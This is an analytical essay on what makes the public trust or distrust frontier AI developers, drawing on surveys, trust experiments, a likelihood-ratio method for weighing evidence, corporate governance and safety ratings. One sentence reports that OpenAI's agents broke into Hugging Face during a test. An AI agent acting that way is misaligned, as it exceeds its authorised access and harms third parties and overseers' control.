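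Such an organisation could hire people who understand frontier models and update its rules faster than Congress could, which addresses part of the case against law. But the companies it regulated could easily capture it, because they would supply much of its expertise and perhaps its money. The same few people already move between policy research, AI companies and government. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

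Congress could make regulatory capture less likely by giving developers a reason to want strict rules for one another. Nuclear companies had such a reason because each had to help pay for the others' accidents. If every frontier developer had to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them, they might be much less tolerant of a careless rival.

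## What actually makes people trust or distrust AI developers?

If one developer's failure made the public distrust all developers, careful companies would have a reason to police careless ones even before Congress legislated. If people trusted only the developers that behaved well, good behaviour would be profitable. Both incentives depend on what makes people trust developers, which is a separate question from whether developers deserve that trust.

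### How Americans feel about AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026, all of which had recruited their participants at random. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The size of the gap depended on the question, as three of the surveys show:

| Survey | Adults and dates | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
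|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488, 22–28 June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup | 3,270, 4–11 May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397, 19–23 March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |

Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's, so a low share of positive answers doesn't mean that everyone else is hostile.

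Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the polling centre AP-NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right.

These questions are about AI, and people can worry about a technology without distrusting the companies that make it. A more relevant figure is that about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. It comes from a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted from 1 November to 11 December 2025 and commissioned by Anthropic, itself an AI company (Anthropic, 2026). *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) repeats the figure without giving a source.

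Anthropic's participants had signed up for an online panel run by the polling company YouGov. Roser excluded polls of this kind because volunteers may differ from everyone else. A huge sample doesn't solve that problem, and Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only chance differences between samples. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its own industry look bad, although low trust in companies does support its argument for regulation. The survey took place before the hacking incidents and the Pentagon dispute of 2026, so it doesn't show how people reacted to them.

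The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the 5,119 adults in another Pew survey distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly.

### Companies, governments and universities

Surveys disagree on whether people trust governments more than AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last. Of the people surveyed, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, and 19% state and local government. In Pew's survey, the government did worse than the companies, with 67% of people distrusting it to regulate AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, found more trust in governments. It reports that 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that companies using AI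 would keep their data safe.

These surveys covered different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Someone could sensibly trust a company to protect her data but not to decide how powerful AI should become.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairer comparison because respondents answered the same question about each institution. The study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents said how confident they were that each institution would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table gives the share with at least moderate confidence.

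| Institution | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 88% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 80% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 75% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

Technology companies scored higher than governments in both groups of countries. But the category included Apple as well as OpenAI, so people who like their phones may have been thinking of Apple.

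People had less confidence in AI systems than in most of these institutions. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their answers or giving them personal information. Although 65% thought the systems were good at their tasks, only 52% thought they were safe and ethically sound. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, people seem to doubt AI's ability less than they doubt whether it will treat them well.

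American attitudes toward AI aren't universal. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that, on average, trust far outweighs distrust in Africa, South America and Asia.

### More use, less trust

Gillespie and colleagues compared their results in 17 countries with those from a survey they had run there in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but people in most of these countries became less willing to rely on AI and less likely to think it trustworthy. In Brazil, trust in AI at work fell from 77% to 56%.

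In the United States, the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Morning Consult describes Americans as souring on AI even as they find more uses for it. In Japan, by contrast, trust rose along with use, and ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users.

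In a single survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trust AI more also use it more, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The fall in trust since 2022 is evidence against the idea that the public will come to trust AI as it gets used to it. Part of the correlation probably exists because people who already trusted AI were more willing to try it. People can also use AI they distrust because it saves time or their employer expects it. A developer therefore can't cite its number of users as evidence that the public trusts it.

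### Do rules and assurances produce trust?

Gillespie and colleagues also tested which attitudes best predicted trust in AI systems, using standard deviations to make the different scales comparable. Faith in institutions was the strongest predictor. When it was one standard deviation higher, trust in AI was 0.62 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.23 for the benefits people expected and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. People who worried more about risks were only slightly less trusting (−0.08).

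The result seems to support Knowles and Richards, who argued that the public's trust depends on a visible system of rules. But faith in institutions included confidence that technology companies and others would use AI in the public's interest, which is already close to trusting AI. It also included a belief that current laws make AI safe, and that belief often had little to do with the laws. 43% of people thought the laws were adequate, but 83% weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their country. Even if all of the other 17% thought the laws were adequate,

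43% − 17% = 26%

of people must have thought so without knowing of any. For them, a general faith in authority may have been doing the work of knowledge.

When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific assurances, 83% of people said these would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular was a right to keep their data out of the system (86%), and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party (74%). But it is easy to agree that a safeguard would be welcome, and people agreed with nearly everything on the list. Researchers have to show a safeguard to some people and not to others to learn whether it changes trust.

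### What experiments show

Few experiments have varied how an AI developer behaves, so most of the evidence comes from related cases. In an experiment published in 2023 by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, 2,675 people in the United States read about a patient choosing between a specialist doctor and a clinic that used AI to make diagnoses. The researchers randomly changed details of the story. When the patient's own doctor explained that the AI had proved more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing the AI clinic rose by 48%, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. When the doctor presented AI as the established and recommended choice, the odds rose by 25%, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 56%.

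People in this experiment responded to evidence of ability, but also to a nudge that contained much less evidence. Both came from a doctor, whom many people already trust. A developer making the same claim about its own product might have had less effect.

Certificates can raise trust too. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a label certifying that the system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially where the stakes were high. But the participants saw only the label, so one from a careless auditor would presumably have worked just as well. The economist Benjamin Edelman found, for example, that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, because the certifier checked little and dubious sites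 had the most to gain from a seal.

Experiments on apologies are also discouraging. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues found that people accused of incompetence regained more trust by apologising, while people accused of dishonesty regained more by denying it. An apology for dishonesty confirms a flaw in someone's character, whereas an apology for a mistake suggests that they will learn from it. If the same is true of AI developers, a company accused of misleading the public has an incentive to deny it even when it is guilty. Kim and colleagues also found that if evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had denied the accusation did worse than people who had apologised, so the public has reason to want investigators with access to the evidence.

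### The penalty for disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments on whether people should admit to using AI in their work. People and organisations that disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those that didn't. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for marking. People seem to regard such work as less legitimate. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

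Schilke and Reimann's findings apply only indirectly to developers. The people they studied used AI for work that others expected them to do themselves, whereas everyone knows that an AI company makes AI. Developers usually disclose test results or failures, and readers might reward their candour.

The difference between disclosure and exposure may still apply. Suppose a developer loses *d* in public trust if it discloses a problem and *e* if someone else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. If it cares only about its reputation, it will disclose the problem when

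p × e > d

If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, a developer is better off disclosing a problem only if the chance of exposure is more than 50%. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators raise that chance, so they can make a selfish company more candid, even about problems they never find.

### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

Trent argues that people treat AI as a single thing, so a failure at one company damages trust in all of them. He offers no study that measured this, but some evidence supports it. Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments, with about 1,400 participants in total, in which an assistant, either human or AI, did something immoral. Participants then thought worse of other assistants of the same kind. When the assistant had its own name, the effect disappeared for humans but persisted for AI. The experiments tested views of assistants,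 and people may distinguish more carefully between companies.

Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that Volkswagen's emissions fraud cost BMW and Mercedes-Benz, among others, billions of dollars in US sales, mainly because it damaged the reputation of German carmakers in general. In consumer experiments, Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found that a scandal was more likely to damage a whole product category when the brand involved was typical of it. By that reasoning, a scandal at OpenAI would probably hurt other developers more than a scandal at one of them would hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT is the chatbot most people know. In the Pew survey that The Next Web reported, 44% of adults had used it.

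It is partly reasonable to think less of other developers after one fails, because they use similar methods, and Anthropic found incidents of its own when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. But this spillover weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because its rivals' failures hurt it however careful it is, and its rivals bear part of the damage from its own failures. Spillover can also give developers a reason to watch one another, as it did in the nuclear industry.

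### Does trust follow trustworthiness?

If public trust depended mainly on how developers behave, it should have changed as their behaviour did. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), which draws on surveys since 2021, reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while developers published safety frameworks, weakened them and let in outside evaluators. The question measures concern rather than trust, and Pew last asked it a month before the Hugging Face attack became public. Even so, there is no sign that most people noticed these changes in developers' behaviour.

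Trust also varies a great deal between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in Nigeria were willing to trust AI systems, but only 25% in Finland. Developers' conduct can't explain much of this gap, because people in both countries use many of the same products and are judging largely the same developers. Some of the gap may come from the method, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people with less internet access. Nigerians may also have more to gain from AI where doctors and teachers are scarce.

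An experiment by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) is more worrying for the patient who asks a chatbot about her epilepsy medicine. They showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an AI model, without saying which were which. Participants trusted the AI answers that doctors had rated inaccurate about as much as the doctors' own answers, and many said they would follow the bad advice. On the causal definition, this trust isn't warranted, because it would hardly change if the chatbot got worse.

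People do respond to some good reasons for distrust when they hear about them. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. That is a sensible reaction to a conflict of interest, though it is only what people say they would do. The problem seems to be more that little evidence about developers reaches people in a form they can use than that people ignore it. Without that evidence, they have to rely on things a careless developer can buy, such as a familiar product, good writing or a reassuring label.

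This also reduces the reward for restraint. In the invented example, a careful developer lost 6 by holding back a dangerous model and gained 10 from people who came to believe it was careful. If only half of those people heard about it, the gain would be 5, less than the loss, and even the careful developer would release the model. In practice, recruits, business customers and regulators follow developers more closely than most of the public does, so a developer's reputation with them may reward good conduct more than its standing in the polls does.

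## What evidence would show that a developer merits public trust?

People who follow news about AI developers need a way to judge which safety policies, delays, incidents and resignations matter. Almost any developer would publish a safety policy, but few would report an embarrassing failure that nobody else had noticed. A usable test has to give such a report more weight than a published policy.

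Judging whether a developer merits trust requires a definite claim to test. A reasonable one is that the developer will protect the people who depend on it even when this is expensive and nobody is watching. Below, "trustworthy" describes a developer that would do this, and "careless" describes one that wouldn't. The claim doesn't cover competence, which needs separate evidence.

### Weighing one piece of evidence

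The formula for weighing restraint works for any other evidence too. We multiply the odds that a developer is trustworthy by the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = chance that a trustworthy developer would do this ÷ chance that a careless one would

A ratio above 1 raises our confidence in the developer, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence barely changes our confidence, however admirable the act sounds.

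Suppose we start with even odds and then learn three things about a developer. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| What the developer does | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if careless | Ratio | Our confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Reports a damaging incident before anyone else finds it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 76% |
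| Quietly drops a promise that had a date | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 44% |

The final odds are 1.06 × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.79, which is a probability of 0.79 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 44%. We end up slightly less confident than when we started, even though two of the three acts were to the developer's credit.

A missing framework would change our confidence in the developer more than a published one does. On the same figures, 5% of trustworthy developers and 10% of careless ones publish no framework, so its absence would halve the odds that the developer is trustworthy and lower our confidence from 50% to 33%.

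Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result is sensitive to them. If only 40% of trustworthy developers would report the incident, the final figure falls from 44% to 35%. If only 20% of careless developers would drop the promise, it rises to 61%. These numbers are too uncertain to use as a developer's score. The test is more useful for comparing pieces of evidence, and as a reminder to ask what a careless developer would have done in the same position.

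### Repeated acts and cheap ones

If reporting one incident triples the odds, reporting five might seem to multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, which would make us more than 99% confident. But suppose the developer found all five in a single search of its records and published them together. Once it had decided to publish the first, it would probably have published the others whatever its character. If a trustworthy developer would go on to publish each of the others with probability 0.9, and a careless one with probability 0.8, each adds a ratio of only 1.125. The five reports together then multiply the odds by

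3 × 1.125⁴ ≈ 4.8

and our confidence rises to 83%.

The same caution applies when a developer announces several measures at once. Anthropic's six-week training delay, 14-day waiting period and extra safety engineers appeared in one essay, so they should count as little more than one decision. A developer can also behave well to impress an audience, for instance before a share offering or a meeting with the president. Even a careless developer is more likely to behave well at such times, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

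Good conduct at low stakes has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how a developer will behave when the stakes are high. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be one of three kinds. A firm developer keeps its promises whatever the sacrifice, a fair-weather one keeps them only when that is easy, and a careless one often breaks even easy promises. The firm and fair-weather developers each keep 98% of their easy promises, and the careless one keeps 70%. If a developer keeps ten easy promises out of ten, there is less than a 2% chance that it is careless, but only a 49% chance that it is firm, because a fair-weather developer is just as likely to produce that record. The chance that it is firm can never rise above 50%, however many easy promises it keeps, so only a promise that is hard to keep can distinguish a firm developer from a fair-weather one.

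### Ranking the evidence

The list below ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The order applies to typical cases, but a very expensive act of restraint could easily outrank a trivial promise.

| Evidence | Why a careless developer might supply it | What would count against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of concern | They cost almost nothing | It tells legislators or investors something different |
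| Disclosures | It chooses what to include | Outsiders expose a serious problem that it already knew about |
| Costly restraint | It may have a commercial reason | It goes ahead when holding back would have been easy |
| Kept promises | Many are cheap to keep | It drops a promise just as the promise becomes expensive |
| Adverse findings in print | The findings may do it little harm | It blocks a finding, or cuts off access after one |
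| Power handed irrevocably to others | It may expect them never to use the power | It keeps a way to take the power back |

Statements come last because a developer can gain from sounding worried. Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Companies can be sued for deceiving investors, so a company's share prospectus is a useful check on its other statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later the company announced the delay to its next model, so its conduct was somewhat better than its prospectus had suggested.

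A company that accepts losses to show restraint in one case may also be less careful in another. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is among the best evidence in its favour. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, records that reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Asked about the strike, Amodei told journalists that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision and the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines. Refusing a contract is therefore evidence that a company has limits, but not that it knows what happens under the contracts it accepts.

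A kept promise is stronger evidence than an act of restraint, but only if the promise is precise. A developer can choose which acts of restraint to publicise, but once it has promised to do something specific by a certain date, outsiders know what to check and when.

xAI shows what can go wrong. Its draft safety framework gave specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests. A trustworthy developer might have had a good reason to revise its thresholds, but it would probably have explained the change.

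Adverse findings from outside evaluators rank higher still because the developer doesn't write them. They count most when they threaten something the developer wants to sell, which METR's reviews of Anthropic haven't yet done. A developer can also withdraw an evaluator's access before the next review, but this is harder if it has given the evaluator, or someone else, power that it can't take back.

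### Who can overrule the management?

Some developers, though not Google DeepMind or Meta, have changed their corporate structure to give someone other than managers and investors the final say. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit controlled the company. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

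The episode shows that legal control can fail if the staff and a large investor can take the company's value elsewhere. A careless developer could therefore give a board complete legal power without expecting to obey it. The episode doesn't show who was right. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

OpenAI's management also proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company in December 2024, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to the Future of Life Institute, a committee of the Foundation oversees safety across OpenAI, but the company's leaders can override its internal Safety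 Advisory Group. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the October change, and it gets more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a set level. The Foundation would therefore lose money if it had to stop a profitable model.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees, and its rules are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They hold special shares that let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three.

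By October 2026 the Trust could choose four of the board's seven directors, but that didn't guarantee it a majority in practice. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and one chosen by investors. If they all voted against the Trust's three directors, Amodei could break the tie as chief executive.

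The share offering gave the founders more power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the October filing, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board. According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. This arrangement may protect Anthropic from investors who want faster profits. But it gives the public little protection from the founders' own mistakes, and the founders haven't irrevocably handed power to the Trust, since they and the employees can overrule it.

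Outsiders may have no way to find out whether the Trust has ever overruled Anthropic's management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions but calls it opaque. The Trust's governing agreement isn't public, and loops adds that the Trust doesn't have to make public filings about it. Anthropic could improve this evidence with little effort by publishing the agreement and a yearly list of the decisions the Trust has questioned or blocked.

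A company can also quietly undo a governance structure. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society, and dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. This counts against xAI much more than never adopting the status would have, because a trustworthy company would have had little reason to hide the change and good reason to correct the court record.

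### What the ratings measure

Few people have time to weigh all this evidence, so they may turn to ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The Institute averaged the grades within each area, then across the six areas.

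SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only developers' safety frameworks. For its 2025 rating, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. For example, a framework should state how much risk the company will accept, name someone responsible for risk, and commit the company to audits.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (grade and score out of 4.3) | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 |
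|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated |

The Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

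SaferAI's rating deliberately covers only the text of each company's framework. Stelling and colleagues check whether it contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is wise or whether the company keeps it. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework describes threats in more detail and uses optional language such as "may" less often. The Institute, which looks at more than the framework, puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, so that score probably deserves less weight.

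Rating promises is still useful because precise promises make later conduct easier to judge. The median framework scored only 18%, and Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would score 51%, so developers could be much more precise without inventing anything. Such ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 2025 score of 34% is for a version of its policy that still included the commitment to pause.

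The judges for the Institute's index consider companies' conduct, including lawsuits, incidents, the treatment of whistleblowers and models' results on safety tests. But a third of the overall grade comes from two of the six areas, safety frameworks and information sharing, which mainly cover what companies have written, signed or said. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call, organised by the Institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A trustworthy company could reasonably disagree with that policy.

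A company's treatment of whistleblowers can differ greatly from its written policy. The Institute scored the companies' written whistleblowing policies out of 10, and the four best were close together: Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Yet the judges found that the records of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta didn't match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement forbidding someone to criticise it. Under the test, a good written policy has a ratio close to 1, and suppressing a critic has a ratio well below 1.

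The biggest limitation, which the Institute states openly, is that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The grades therefore can't show whether a developer tells the truth, which is part of what the public wants to know, and a developer that lied skilfully in its reports would get a better grade than one that admitted its faults.

In July 2026, the index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. One failure doesn't refute a rating, and a company that tests more may have more accidents during testing. The judges also knew of a related weakness, because OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. But the index considered evidence only up to 3 June, so its latest grades don't reflect the summer's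 incidents or the later delays and embedded evaluators.

Another new rating has a similar name but measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced this index on 1 December. Its testers question the models directly, so they don't have to rely on what the developers say. The results could help someone choose a chatbot, but they are little evidence of whether its developer would admit a mistake.

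A better rating of developers would follow the ranking of evidence more closely. It could list every promise that has a date or a number and record whether the company kept it and what keeping it cost. It could also record who revealed each serious incident first:

self-reporting rate = serious incidents the developer revealed first ÷ all serious incidents known to the public

This rate would make a developer look better than it should if its hidden incidents never came to light, so the rating would also have to include how much access outsiders had.

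### Can outsiders ever know enough?

Someone might object that all this evidence comes from companies that control what the public sees. If a careless developer can produce the same evidence as a trustworthy one, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence can't help the public tell them apart.

The public can reasonably trust a developer without being certain about it, just as banks lend to companies whose books they can't fully check and juries convict people without having seen the crime. Outsiders can also learn from what a developer doesn't publish, if publishing it would have been easy. Suppose 70% of trustworthy developers would publish a safety figure, and 30% of careless ones would. If we start out 50% confident that a developer is trustworthy and it doesn't publish the figure, our confidence falls to 30%. If publishing the figure would help criminals, its absence is much weaker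 evidence, because trustworthy developers would withhold it too.

The objection is right about much of the present evidence, especially about training and internal use, but that doesn't justify giving developers the benefit of the doubt. If no evidence of a developer's trustworthiness reaches the public, trust in it isn't warranted, even if it is trustworthy. The developer can also change this more easily than anyone else, by admitting evaluators and giving up its right to silence them.

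### Are the stakes too high?

A more radical objection is that no private body could merit trust with a technology this dangerous. The Institute's judges came close to this view in July, when they concluded that the credibility of AI safety could no longer rest on companies governing themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from their report that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

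We can partly test this objection with arithmetic. Suppose that trusting a developer brings a benefit B if it is trustworthy and a loss L if it is careless. Trusting it is worthwhile only if

odds that it is trustworthy > L ÷ B

The patient who asks about her epilepsy medicine might lose 20 times as much from bad advice as she would gain from good advice. She would then need odds of at least 20 to 1 that the developer is careful before relying on its chatbot. If she started from even odds, three independent pieces of evidence that each tripled the odds would be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This calculation exaggerates her danger, because it assumes that a careless developer's chatbot always gives bad advice.

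If the possible loss were a million times the benefit, as it might be in a catastrophe that killed millions, she would need 13 independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. No developer has nearly that much, and few will face 13 unrelated decisions that each put a lot of money at risk. The objection is therefore correct for a decision on that scale, because no realistic record of good behaviour would justify letting a developer make it alone.

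The argument also applies to a government laboratory, which would need the same odds and might be more secretive. How much the public has to trust a developer depends on whether anyone can stop the people in charge. If a regulator could block a dangerous model, the public would have to trust the developer only to answer the regulator's questions honestly, rather than to make the whole decision. A developer's record of disclosing bad news is directly relevant to whether it would answer honestly.
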